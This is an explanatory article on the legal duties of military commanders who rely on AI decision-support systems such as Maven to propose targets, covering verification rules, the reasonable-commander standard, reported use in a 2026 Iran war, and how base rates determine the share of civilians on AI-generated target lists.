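# Commander responsibility for AI-supported targeting decisions: what a commander needs to know before relying on the system

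## How an AI recommendation becomes a targeting decision

Armed forces increasingly use software to search satellite images, phone records and other surveillance data for people, vehicles and buildings that might be worth attacking. The software lists these as proposed targets for officers, and a person approves or refuses each strike. The law of armed conflict (the treaties and customary rules on the conduct of war) requires the people who plan and decide on an attack to check that its target is lawful, even when software recommended it. Commander responsibility for AI-supported targeting decisions covers what those people need to know before relying on the software, and who is accountable for the result when a recommendation is wrong.

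An AI decision-support system uses artificial intelligence to propose or rank targets or courses of action and leaves the decision to a human. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, adds that such a system may also calculate the civilian harm expected from an attack. Computerised decision aids are much older than AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that uses a fixed formula to work out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, so the same input always gives the same answer and anyone can check the calculation. AI systems instead extract statistical patterns from large sets of data, and their users often struggle to follow how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens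 human judgment, while in some reported uses the software appears to have weakened it.

Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, whereas decision-support systems can also shape the earlier work of drawing up target lists and choosing the means of attack. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies a target can strike at once, but the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only when people act on it. How much protection this gives depends on those people, and Blanchard and Bruun warn that over-reliance can turn them into passive approvers, at which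 point the system differs little in practice from an autonomous weapon.

### From sensor data to an approved strike

Suppose an army is fighting an armed group whose members wear no uniform. The army has phone records, addresses and drone footage covering most of a city's residents, and its software flags one man as a possible member of the group. People have already made several decisions that led to this recommendation, and they must make several more before anyone fires.

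Somebody first had to decide which class of people the army may lawfully attack, a step Wolf calls legal qualification. In the example, the army treats all active members of the group as lawful targets, except those who are out of the fight because they are wounded or have surrendered. Commanders are responsible for such decisions and take advice from military lawyers. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, by Lyngaas for CNN, describes the role of these lawyers in American forces, where they are called judge advocates. Wolf finds few concrete signs that states want to give this decision to AI. But if commanders define the class so broadly that it includes civilians, the army will attack civilians even if every later stage works perfectly.

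Next, the army chooses how to sort individuals into the class. Soldiers could judge people face to face, analysts could read files one by one, or software could score everybody and leave an operator to confirm the results. Each method has its own error rate, and Wolf sees no intrinsic reason why the AI method's must be the highest.

The army must also choose the signs to look for. The man's membership of the group makes him a lawful target, but no sensor can observe membership. The software therefore infers it from observable signs, called proxy features. A uniform is a very good proxy in a conventional war. Where nobody wears one, the developers combine many weak signs, such as frequent changes of phone or address. In an example with invented numbers, Wolf gives a person who shows all ten signs on a list a 90% probability of belonging to the group, and a person who shows nine of them a probability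 of 80% or 75%, depending on which one is missing. A civilian can change phones often too, so the software can misidentify someone even if it detects every sign correctly.

The man is classified only at this stage. Intelligence analysts supply the data, the software gives him a score, and it proposes him for the class because his score passes a set threshold. The magazine *+972* reported, in a disputed account, that Israel's Lavender system worked this way in Gaza. An operator then accepts or rejects the proposal. Either the software or the operator can make a mistake and classify a man who does not even show the chosen signs.

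The army then has a database entry, but it still has to locate the man and confirm that he is the figure on the drone feed. Wolf observes that a soldier who meets a uniformed fighter needs only to classify him, and a unit hunting a named commander needs only to identify him, but a system that picks names out of a population requires both steps. Each step can fail. If 90 of every 100 people the system marks belong to the group, and the unit sent after each of them finds the right person 90% of the time, about 81 of 100 attacks would reach the intended member of the group, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. The other 19 would go wrong because the system marked a civilian or the unit mistook someone else for the target.

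Misidentification also happens with buildings, and without AI. During the Kosovo war, NATO bombed the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade because the attackers mistook it for a different building, not because anyone had judged an embassy to be a lawful target.

Review and approval come last, and they involve more than one "human in the loop." The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that draws largely on unnamed officials, lists those who traditionally take part on the American side: intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, "targeteers" (staff who prepare targets for attack), lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. Under British doctrine, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a legal adviser considers whether the force could strike the target in compliance with international law, and a policy adviser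 considers whether it should. The commander then approves or refuses the strike. Wolf uses the term "detection rate" for the share of the system's wrongly marked civilians whom the human operator catches. If the operator and later reviewers miss such an error, the force attacks a civilian unless the launch crew notices the mistake at the last moment.

These stages are an analytical scheme that no army's manual sets out in quite this form, but Wolf matches them to existing NATO and American procedure. Legal qualification corresponds to what the manuals call target development or validation. Classification and identification fall within the first steps of the sequence "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess".

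### The Maven Smart System in the Iran war

The main current example is the Maven Smart System, which the United States has used in its war against Iran since 28 February 2026. It grew out of Project Maven, a 2017 Pentagon programme that applied image recognition to drone footage because analysts could not keep up with the volume. Google was the original AI contractor but let the contract lapse after more than 3,000 employees protested, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). The data-analytics company Palantir now makes the system. Anthropic's language model Claude became part of it in late 2024, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

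Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into a single picture of the battlefield. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 data inputs. The system can then list targets by type, such as missile batteries or communications nodes, and rank them by importance. It also proposes which unit is best placed to attack, by what route and with which munitions. After a strike, it can process the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes. Klare reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that officers used to move this information between eight or nine separate systems.

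What is public about Maven's part in the war comes partly from officials speaking on the record and partly from people who would not give their names. The official statements are mostly about scale and speed:

- CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 6 April, puts the number of targets struck at more than 13,000. CENTCOM is US Central Command, which conducts the campaign.
- Stanley tied that number to the software in September. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes him as crediting Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. James Mazol, another senior Pentagon official, said that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January to over 100,000.
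- Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led Central Command before the war, said that it had built a system able to strike over a thousand targets every 24 hours, Lyngaas reports.
- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that "humans make decisions", and a Pentagon official told CNN that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

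*US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report in which two people familiar with the planning said that Maven and Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets before the war, with exact coordinates and a ranking. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so if both numbers are right, the software did not originate all of them. The anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that staff also fed sites already on file into Maven, and that some came back as recommended targets for the first day. One was a school in Minab that the files still listed as a military site. An AI "recommendation" can therefore be a new find or an old human judgment that the software has moved up a list. A commander would need to know which, because the two call for different checks.

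The same officials said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, and that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on its AI. Palantir responded that there is no evidence its software was at fault in the Minab strike, the Los Angeles Times reports.

Both groups of sources describe software that proposes targets quickly and people who approve them, but neither gives the figures that would show how the approval worked. The 13,000 figure counts targets struck. Without the number of proposals that reviewers rejected, nobody can tell whether they were filtering the lists or approving them with little scrutiny. How long they had for each review is just as uncertain. The commentary in War on the Rocks divides a day by a thousand strikes to get roughly 86 seconds per decision. This is a fair measure of tempo but a poor measure of review time,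 since several teams can work in parallel and staff had worked on the first day's list before the war began. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who calls the time for review "exceedingly small" but gives no measurement.

The Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike might settle some of this. In October, the Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited unnamed sources who said senior officials wanted to hold back the findings until after the 3 November elections. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

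Maven is also hard to evaluate because the model inside it is changing. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump barred government agencies from using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it, after a dispute over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon has recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace Claude. Whatever officers learned about Maven's typical mistakes with Claude may not apply to its replacement.

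### Right and wrong recommendations

Whenever a system classifies a person or an object, one of four things happens.

| | The system marks it as a target | The system does not mark it |
|---|---|---|
| It is a lawful target | Correct (true positive) | Wrong: a false negative |
| It is a civilian or a civilian object | Wrong: a false positive | Correct (true negative) |

A false positive is a civilian or civilian object that the system marks as a target, and a strike based on that error can kill civilians. A false negative is a real target that the system fails to mark, which leaves an enemy fighter or weapon in action against the commander's own side.

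A human reviewer has a chance to reject a false positive but never sees a false negative, because the software puts forward only what it has marked. Some other source of intelligence would have to reveal a target the software missed.

A count of targets struck includes false positives that passed review as well as correct recommendations, so someone has to investigate after a strike to tell them apart. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the system's answer afterwards. Without that check, a military cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

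The commander has to decide before any such investigation, and a single proposal on a screen carries no sign of which kind it is. What a commander can find out in advance is how often, and under what conditions, the system's proposals are wrong. That comes down to five questions:

1. Who is in the area, and what share of them are lawful targets?
2. How well does the system tell targets from civilians?
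3. How old are its data, and when does someone update them?
4. Which of the two errors does its setting favour?
5. How does it exclude protected people and places, such as medical staff and hospitals?

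## Why the duty to distinguish rests with people

A commander needs answers to these five questions because the law of armed conflict requires attackers to verify their targets. Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. More than 170 states are parties to it, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. They must still follow customary law, the unwritten rules that states observe because they accept them as binding. In the wars in Iran and Gaza, the treaty's rules therefore bind these states only where they are also customary.

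### The rules on distinction, doubt and verification

Article 48 sets out the basic rule of distinction. The parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and they may direct their operations only against military objectives. The rule is also customary law. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, notes in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that it binds the United States even though the treaty does not.

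Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank qualifies by its nature. A bridge or a phone tower may qualify while enemy forces depend on it and stop qualifying once they move on, so recognising a bridge in a satellite image does little to establish whether it is a military objective. States also widely accept this definition as customary law. The United States reads it more broadly than most and includes objects that sustain the enemy's war effort, such as oil facilities that fund it.

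Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), if there is doubt whether a house, a school or another normally civilian building is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule on persons applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after commanders have assessed the information reasonably available to them, and that the rule does not override their duty to protect their own troops.

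The customary status of the rules on doubt is much less settled. A large 2005 study of customary law by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discussed doubt but did not list either presumption as a separate rule. The United States rejected the presumption about buildings in its official report on the 1991 Gulf War, arguing that it shifted the burden of establishing a building's use from the defender, who knows the facts, to the attacker, who often does not. The Pentagon's 2015 *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status, for persons or objects.

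Since a July 2023 revision, the manual has required commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This is much closer to the treaty, but the wording still differs. Suppose the software gives the man flagged in the city a 70% probability of belonging to the armed group, and nothing else is known about him. A 30% chance that he is a civilian is hard to describe as anything but doubt, so under the treaty wording the army should not attack him. Under the American wording, a commander could at least argue that the information "indicates" membership.

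Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, that it is not a civilian or a civilian object, and that it has no special protection of the kind hospitals have. Wolf thinks the rule is probably customary law in both wars between states and civil wars.

The word "plan" matters for AI because people make many of the choices behind a recommendation before anyone approves a strike. Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage at which a precaution could prevent a mistaken attack. In one of his examples, an army gathers careful evidence that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to bomb from so high that they cannot tell it from similar civilian factories nearby. If verification ended with the legal assessment of the factory, the army could lawfully be careless in identifying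 it from the air and bomb the wrong one. By the same reasoning, staff officers who choose the software's proxy features or set its threshold for a campaign are planning attacks, so the duty applies to them as well as to the officer who approves each strike.

### Why software cannot hold the duty

None of these articles, drafted in the 1970s, mentions software. The argument for leaving the duty with people starts from whom the rules cover. Article 48 applies to the parties to the conflict, which are states and organised armed groups. Article 57 applies to those who plan or decide upon attacks. A targeting program belongs to neither group. It is equipment that a party to the conflict uses, in the same legal position as a radar. As Trumbull states in the Lieber Institute article, these obligations therefore apply to humans, who cannot delegate them to machines.

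The rules also require judgement. Somebody has to decide whether destroying a bridge would bring a definite military advantage today, and whether the remaining doubt about a person is serious. Article 51(5)(b), the proportionality rule, also requires somebody to decide whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. People must make these assessments in good faith, which means honestly and after a real attempt to find out the facts. A program can calculate the probability that someone belongs to an armed group, but it cannot act in good or bad faith.

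Finally, a legal duty requires somebody who can answer for a breach. A court can try an officer, and a state can owe compensation, but a program cannot be tried or owe anything. If the duty passed to the software, nobody would face consequences for a breach. In 2019, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons, adopted a guiding principle that people must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because they cannot transfer accountability to machines. The principle is not binding, but both the United States and Russia accepted it.

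If the duty stays with people, an AI output can only be evidence for their decision. A commander should treat it much like an informant's report and ask how reliable the source has been, what it could have observed, and whether anything else supports or contradicts it. A commander who says "the system flagged him" still has to explain why the system was good enough to rely on. An army can test software on thousands of known cases and measure how often it is wrong, which it can't do with an informant.

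This argument would hold even if a program separated fighters from civilians more accurately than any analyst. Commanders would then have good reason to use the program, and the duty to do everything feasible might even require them to. Its output would be very strong evidence, but the people who relied on it would still have to justify the attack.

The argument also does not prove that a human must approve every strike. Trumbull thinks an autonomous weapon can be lawful if the commander knows enough about the weapon and the area to make the required judgements before activating it. Having a person approve each target is one way to fulfil the duty, and its value depends on what that person knows.

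### What "feasible" requires

Article 57 requires everything feasible, which is less than everything possible. States discussed the word "feasible" at length when they negotiated the protocol. Wolf says it is usually read as practicable or practically possible, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Two later protocols, one on incendiary weapons and one on mines, define feasible precautions in almost the same words, and the United States has joined both.

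Wolf weighs the number of civilians a precaution would save from death or injury against its military disadvantages, such as slower operations, more staff, greater risk to the attacker's own troops or enemy fighters who escape. He considers the precaution feasible when the benefit outweighs the disadvantages. Suppose the developers could halve the number of civilians whom a system wrongly marks, but doing so would delay its use. If two in every ten people it marks are civilians, the improvement removes 100 civilians from a list of 1,000. If only one in 100 is a civilian, it removes five. The law may require the delay in the first case but not in the second, and nobody can tell which case applies without first measuring the errors. Wolf therefore treats that measurement as a precaution too.

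An army may weigh military burdens in this way only when it chooses precautions. Such burdens cannot justify attacking people it knows to be civilians, because that prohibition has no feasibility exception.

Wolf's formula is more precise than the law behind it. The accepted definition lists considerations to take into account but gives no method for weighing a six-hour delay against the lives of five civilians, and states have never agreed on one. An army can also create its own constraints. If a headquarters decides to strike a thousand targets a day and assigns only a few people to check them, longer checks become impracticable for those people. The army has not necessarily done everything feasible, because the people who planned the attacks also chose the pace and the staffing. Lack of time is a much stronger argument for a unit under fire than for a headquarters that prepared its target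 list before the war began.

### The Rendulic case and the reasonable commander

The law judges a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. Lawyers usually trace this standard to the trial of Lothar Rendulic, a German general whom an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried with other officers in 1947 and 1948. In autumn 1944, his army was retreating from Finland through northern Norway. Rendulic expected Soviet forces to pursue him closely, so he ordered his troops to remove the population and destroy the houses and facilities that the pursuers could use, but the pursuit did not come.

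The tribunal accepted that, in hindsight, there had been no military need for the destruction. But it judged the situation as it had appeared to Rendulic at the time and acquitted him on this charge, though it convicted him of other crimes. Its reasoning protected an honestly mistaken commander only if he had reached his conclusion "after giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities".

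Later cases made the test more objective. In 2003, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had commanded the forces besieging Sarajevo. The tribunal explained proportionality from the standpoint of a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position who makes reasonable use of the available information. A commander who honestly believes a target is lawful can fail this test if the belief is careless.

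### Whether a commander gains by not asking

Judging people on the information they had can seem to reward ignorance. Suppose two commanders use the same software. The first has it tested, learns that three in ten of the people it marks are civilians, and relies on it anyway. The second relies on it without ever asking how accurate it is. If the law considered only what each commander knew, the second would be in a better legal position.

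States differ on which information matters when judging a commander's decision. When Austria ratified the protocol in 1982, it declared that the decisive information was what was "actually available" to the commander at the time. Britain's declaration refers instead to information from all sources that is "reasonably available", which includes answers that a commander could easily have obtained. Trumbull's Lieber Institute article uses a similar test, saying that combatants must make reasonable assessments based on what they know or reasonably should know.

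The British reading fits Article 57 better because the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target includes seeking further information. That duty would mean very little if a commander could satisfy it by looking only at the information already at hand.

A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the ICTY's prosecutor set this out in its June 2000 report. Under the report's central passage, which Wolf quotes, a commander must set up "an effective intelligence gathering system to collect and evaluate information" about potential targets, and must direct the forces to use the technical means they have to identify targets properly during operations. On this view, the commander who never asked about the software's errors failed in a duty regardless of what he knew.

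The report was advice to a prosecutor, so it has less authority than a judgment. It was also lenient in places. It left commanders some discretion over which resources to use, and it reasoned that a small number of failures did not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they had worked in a very high percentage of cases. That reasoning is less reassuring at the pace of the Iran campaign, where precautions that worked for 99% of 13,000 targets would still have failed for 130.

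The committee considered it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible for the Chinese Embassy strike, because another agency had given them wrong information. This conclusion is the hardest to reconcile with a demanding duty to ask. A commander who relied on a test report that later proved false could make the same defence, but one who never asked for a report would have a much weaker case, because nobody had misled him. The committee was also considering only individual guilt, and a state can be responsible for an unlawful attack even when no individual is guilty of a crime.

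How much a commander must find out depends on rank. A battalion commander cannot test a targeting model during a war and has to rely on the testing and legal review that the armed forces carried out before issuing it. But that commander can ask for the results and check whether the tests covered conditions like those in the area of operations. A theatre commander can do more, such as order analysts to investigate a random sample of the system's recommendations. If nobody can provide an error rate, that is a reason to require independent confirmation before each attack.

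### No fixed level of certainty

The law does not set a probability, such as 80%, above which a target becomes lawful. Trumbull points out that absolute certainty is not necessary, because combatants often have to act on incomplete or even faulty information. At the other extreme, the rules on doubt forbid attacking people merely because they might be fighters. Between the two, the ICTY in the Galić case asked whether it was reasonable, in the attacker's circumstances, to believe that the person was a combatant.

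Governments can require a higher level of certainty as policy. In 2013, the Obama administration required, for drone strikes outside areas of active hostilities, "near certainty" that the intended target was present and that no civilian would be killed or injured. It did not define "near certainty" as a percentage either.

Trumbull's example in the Lieber Institute article shows why a single number would be difficult to write into law. He imagines an autonomous drone that searches for enemy armoured vehicles and identifies them with 99% accuracy, but mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. Sending it over a town during the school run looks indefensible. At night, however, the buses are empty and parked, mostly at schools, and the operator can program the drone to stay at least 500 feet from every school. The danger to children is then much lower, even though the software's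 error rate is the same.

The same applies when software only proposes targets. A doubtful recommendation about an isolated radar site and one about a man in a crowded apartment block can have the same score but need different amounts of checking. Wolf adds that if a system wrongly marks an extremely large number of civilians and its operators do not correct it, its use may amount to an indiscriminate attack, meaning one that does not properly distinguish civilians from lawful targets. He does not say how many would be enough, and no court has had to decide.

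### The official wordings on human judgement

Governments and international bodies have also adopted general statements on the human role in using military AI. These differ in wording and in the systems they cover.

- The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, requires designers to make sure that the people in charge of a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.
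- Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.
- NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits its members to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and with "clear human responsibility". It covers all military AI applications, so it includes decision-support systems.
- "Meaningful human control" is the phrase that campaigners and many states prefer. The British organisation Article 36 popularised it in 2013. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that people cannot meaningfully control, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).
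- The ICRC has asked for specific limits on autonomous weapons. It wants states to ban those that are unpredictable or that target people directly and to restrict the rest, as A News reports in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). On AI more generally, it argued in a 2019 paper that such tools should assist human decision-makers and not replace them.

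The American word "judgment" gives a government more freedom than "control". A commander can exercise judgment once, before launching a weapon, whereas control suggests that somebody can still intervene afterwards. "Appropriate" and "context-appropriate" add flexibility, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) points out that the American phrase has lacked a clear definition. "Meaningful" is not much more precise. Under any of these formulas, it is unclear whether an officer who spends two minutes on a file has done enough.

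American officials sometimes describe their policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official claimed that Directive 3000.09 keeps a human operator in the loop whenever forces use autonomous capabilities. But the directive requires appropriate human judgement, and it permits autonomous weapons, whose operators do not approve each target.

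It is also unclear whether the directive covers systems like Maven, because it governs weapon systems, and a program that proposes targets for a human to approve is not obviously a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the government should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right.

A Senate committee has proposed a step towards this. In June 2026 it approved a draft defence bill that would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate levels of human judgement, NOTUS reports. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require systems to allow human supervision and intervention and to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. Those records would help a commander find out why the software had flagged a particular man. NOTUS objects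 that the draft does not explain what the human judgement should consist of.

### Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva conference

The directive dates from 2012. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023 but left its core unchanged (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline, and the 2023 text is the latest version that outsiders can confirm.

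The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and requires AI systems to comply with applicable law. Its paragraph on accountability makes commanders answerable for free speech, privacy and civil liberties but does not mention civilians in war.

The Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how American forces choose what to attack, has changed more clearly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that officials approved in April without announcing it. A new chapter says that humans currently initiate actions and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not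 select or strike targets autonomously. The chapter's forecast and the Pentagon's response can both be accurate, since the response was about present practice.

The main international negotiations on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to A News. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the outcome and noted that 163 states in a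 UN committee had called for negotiations the month before.

The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few states can block what a majority wants. More than 100 states supported a new treaty, but Russia drew out the talks and the United States opposed binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting.

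A September dispute over the experts' draft was closer to the subject of AI recommendations. An earlier version had required a human to verify AI-identified military targets before a strike. According to Главком's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, American and Russian delegates had that clause removed on the last day of the talks, along with requirements that systems work "predictably" and "reliably". The Ukrainian site was relaying a *Washington Post* story based on three unnamed sources with knowledge of the closed sessions.

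Removing the clause from a draft did not change Article 57 or customary law, so people who plan attacks must still do everything feasible to verify their targets. But the clause would have turned a general duty into a specific step that outsiders could check for. The Geneva talks are about autonomous weapons, not decision-support systems, so even a binding protocol would probably leave the officers who approve Maven's recommendations with the same duties they have now.

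## The population in the area and the share who are lawful targets

The share of fighters on a list of proposed targets depends on both the software and the population whose data it searches. In a town where one resident in five is a fighter, a system that rarely mistakes civilians for fighters will produce a list made up almost entirely of fighters. Where only one resident in 500 is a fighter, the same system's list will be mostly civilians, because there are far more civilians for each fighter and the system misidentifies them at the same rate.

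### How to work out the share of civilians on a list

The software's sensitivity is the share of lawful targets that it marks, and its false positive rate is the share of assessed civilians that it wrongly marks. A commander looking at a list needs the false discovery rate, which is the share of people on the list who are civilians. Calculating it requires the first two rates and the base rate, which is the share of the assessed population who are lawful targets.

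In an invented city of 100,000 residents, 2,000 are fighters whom the army may lawfully attack. The system has a sensitivity of 90%, so it marks 1,800 of the fighters. Its false positive rate is 1%, so it also marks 980 of the 98,000 civilians. About 35% of the 2,780 people on the resulting list are therefore civilians.

The same steps give a general formula. If p is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false positive rate, then fighters on the list make up s × p of the whole population and civilians on the list make up f × (1 − p). The false discovery rate is the civilian part divided by the total:

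false discovery rate = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + sp]

With the software unchanged, the result depends heavily on how many fighters there are.

| Fighters among 100,000 residents | Fighters marked | Civilians marked | Share of the list who are civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 998 | 85% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 980 | 35% |
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 800 | 4% |

The number of civilians on the list hardly changes from row to row, while the number of fighters grows a hundredfold. With these error rates, civilians outnumber fighters on the list whenever fighters make up less than about 1.1% of the population. To reduce the civilian share of the list from 35% to 4% in the city with 2,000 fighters, the developers would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.08%.

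At 35%, being on the list could not justify an attack on a person without further evidence. At 4%, the commander has much better reason to rely on the system, but the list still includes 800 civilians.

An average for the whole city can also hide large differences between districts. Suppose 1,500 of the 2,000 fighters are in one district of 10,000 people and the other 500 are spread among the remaining 90,000. In the first district, the system marks 1,350 fighters and 85 civilians, so 6% of the names are civilians. In the rest of the city, it marks 450 fighters and 895 civilians, so 67% are civilians. A commander who knew only the citywide figure of 35% would be too suspicious of the names from the first district and far too trusting of the others.

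Armies can raise the base rate by assessing fewer people. If analysts first pick out 5,000 residents with a known link to the armed group, and 1,500 of them are fighters, the formula gives a false discovery rate of 2.5%. That figure is probably too low, because the other 3,500 are civilians who were picked for looking suspicious, and the software may mark them for the same reasons. If it wrongly marks 10% of them instead of 1%, civilians make up 21% of the list.

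### Two measures called "rate of false positives"

Legal writing often uses the phrase "rate of false positives" for both the false positive rate and the false discovery rate. Wolf does so in an otherwise careful article. He defines the phrase as the rate at which people who are not targets are wrongly classified as targets, which is the false positive rate. Later he supposes that people who show every sign on a list have a 99% probability of belonging to the armed group, and he gives the rate of false positives as 1 in 100. That is a false discovery rate, because it is the share of civilians among the people marked. His legal argument still holds, since it requires only that more wrongly marked civilians call for more precautions, but the confusion could mislead a commander who has to act on the number.

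Suppose a contractor reports a "rate of false positives" of 1%, meaning that the system wrongly flags 1% of civilians as targets. The commander takes it to mean that 1% of the names on the list are civilians, and so expects about 28 civilians among the 2,780 names when there are actually 980.

A correctly labelled false discovery rate can also mislead. Suppose the contractor tests the same software on 1,000 known fighters and 1,000 known civilians. The software marks 900 of the fighters and ten of the civilians, so the contractor can truthfully report that 99% of the people marked were fighters. That figure applies only where half the population are fighters. In the invented city, it would be 65%.

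Improvements are also easy to misread. Halving the false positive rate to 0.5% would lower the false discovery rate in the city from 35% to only 21%, because removing civilians from the list also shortens it. Whenever someone quotes an error rate, the commander should ask what it is a percentage of and which population the testers used.

### What a commander must know about the population

The base rate requires counts of the people in the area and of the lawful targets among them. The second count is usually much harder to get. It must also match the class of people the army has decided it may attack. If an intelligence estimate of an armed group's strength includes its clerks and political officials, but the army treats only active fighters as lawful targets, the estimate will make the list look safer than it is. Uncertainty in the count also makes the false discovery rate uncertain. If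 the city might contain anywhere from 1,000 to 4,000 fighters, the rate could be anywhere from 52% down to 21%.

Displacement can change both the number of civilians in an area and the software's error rate. If half the civilians flee the invented city and all the fighters stay, the system marks only 490 civilians and the false discovery rate falls to 21%. But displaced people often change phone and address, which the software may count as signs of membership. If displacement doubled the false positive rate to 2%, the system would again mark 980 civilians and the false discovery rate would return to its earlier level. Civilians who stay after a warning to leave are still civilians, so an army can't assume that the remaining population is hostile.

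A low base rate is much less dangerous where soldiers reliably wear uniform. If software that recognised uniforms wrongly marked one civilian in 10,000 as a fighter, the list for the invented city would include about ten civilians and 1,800 fighters. When fighters hide among civilians, the software has to sort through the most civilians with weaker evidence.

Some civilians are easier to mistake for fighters than others. In many countries, herders, shopkeepers and private guards carry rifles. Cooks, cleaners and mechanics travel to military bases every day, so their phones may show much the same movements as a soldier's. Working at a base does not make a civilian a lawful target. A system with a false positive rate of 1% across a whole city could have a rate of 20% among night watchmen, so a commander needs to know which of these groups live in the area and roughly how large they are.

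The population also changes by the hour. A school may hold several hundred children in the morning and nobody at night, while an apartment block may be nearly empty at noon and full by evening. These changes matter even if the system has identified the right person. According to the disputed *+972* report, an Israeli program called "Where's Daddy?" alerted operators when a listed man reached his home. Wolf observes that attacking people at home would appear to maximise harm to those around them. A commander therefore needs to know both what share of the people in the data are fighters and who will be near the target at the time of the strike.

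### Where the data come from

Censuses and local records give a starting figure for the population, but war soon makes them wrong. Satellites and drones can show traffic, crowds and lit windows, but not people indoors. Phone location data are more current, but they count handsets, so they miss small children and anyone else without a phone. If the network fails, a crowded district can look empty.

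Palantir, the company behind Maven, sells tools that search such data for signs of civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes one, the Collateral Concern Check Framework, which searches for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places within a set distance of a proposed target. The search always includes the American No Strike List, a database of protected sites, and commanders choose the other data sets, the distance and the number of checks. Because the list can be out of date, Palantir suggests adding phone locations, recent social media posts and material from aid organisations. A second product, Target Workbench, can use AI to look for civilians who are only temporarily in an area, and users confirm or reject what it finds.

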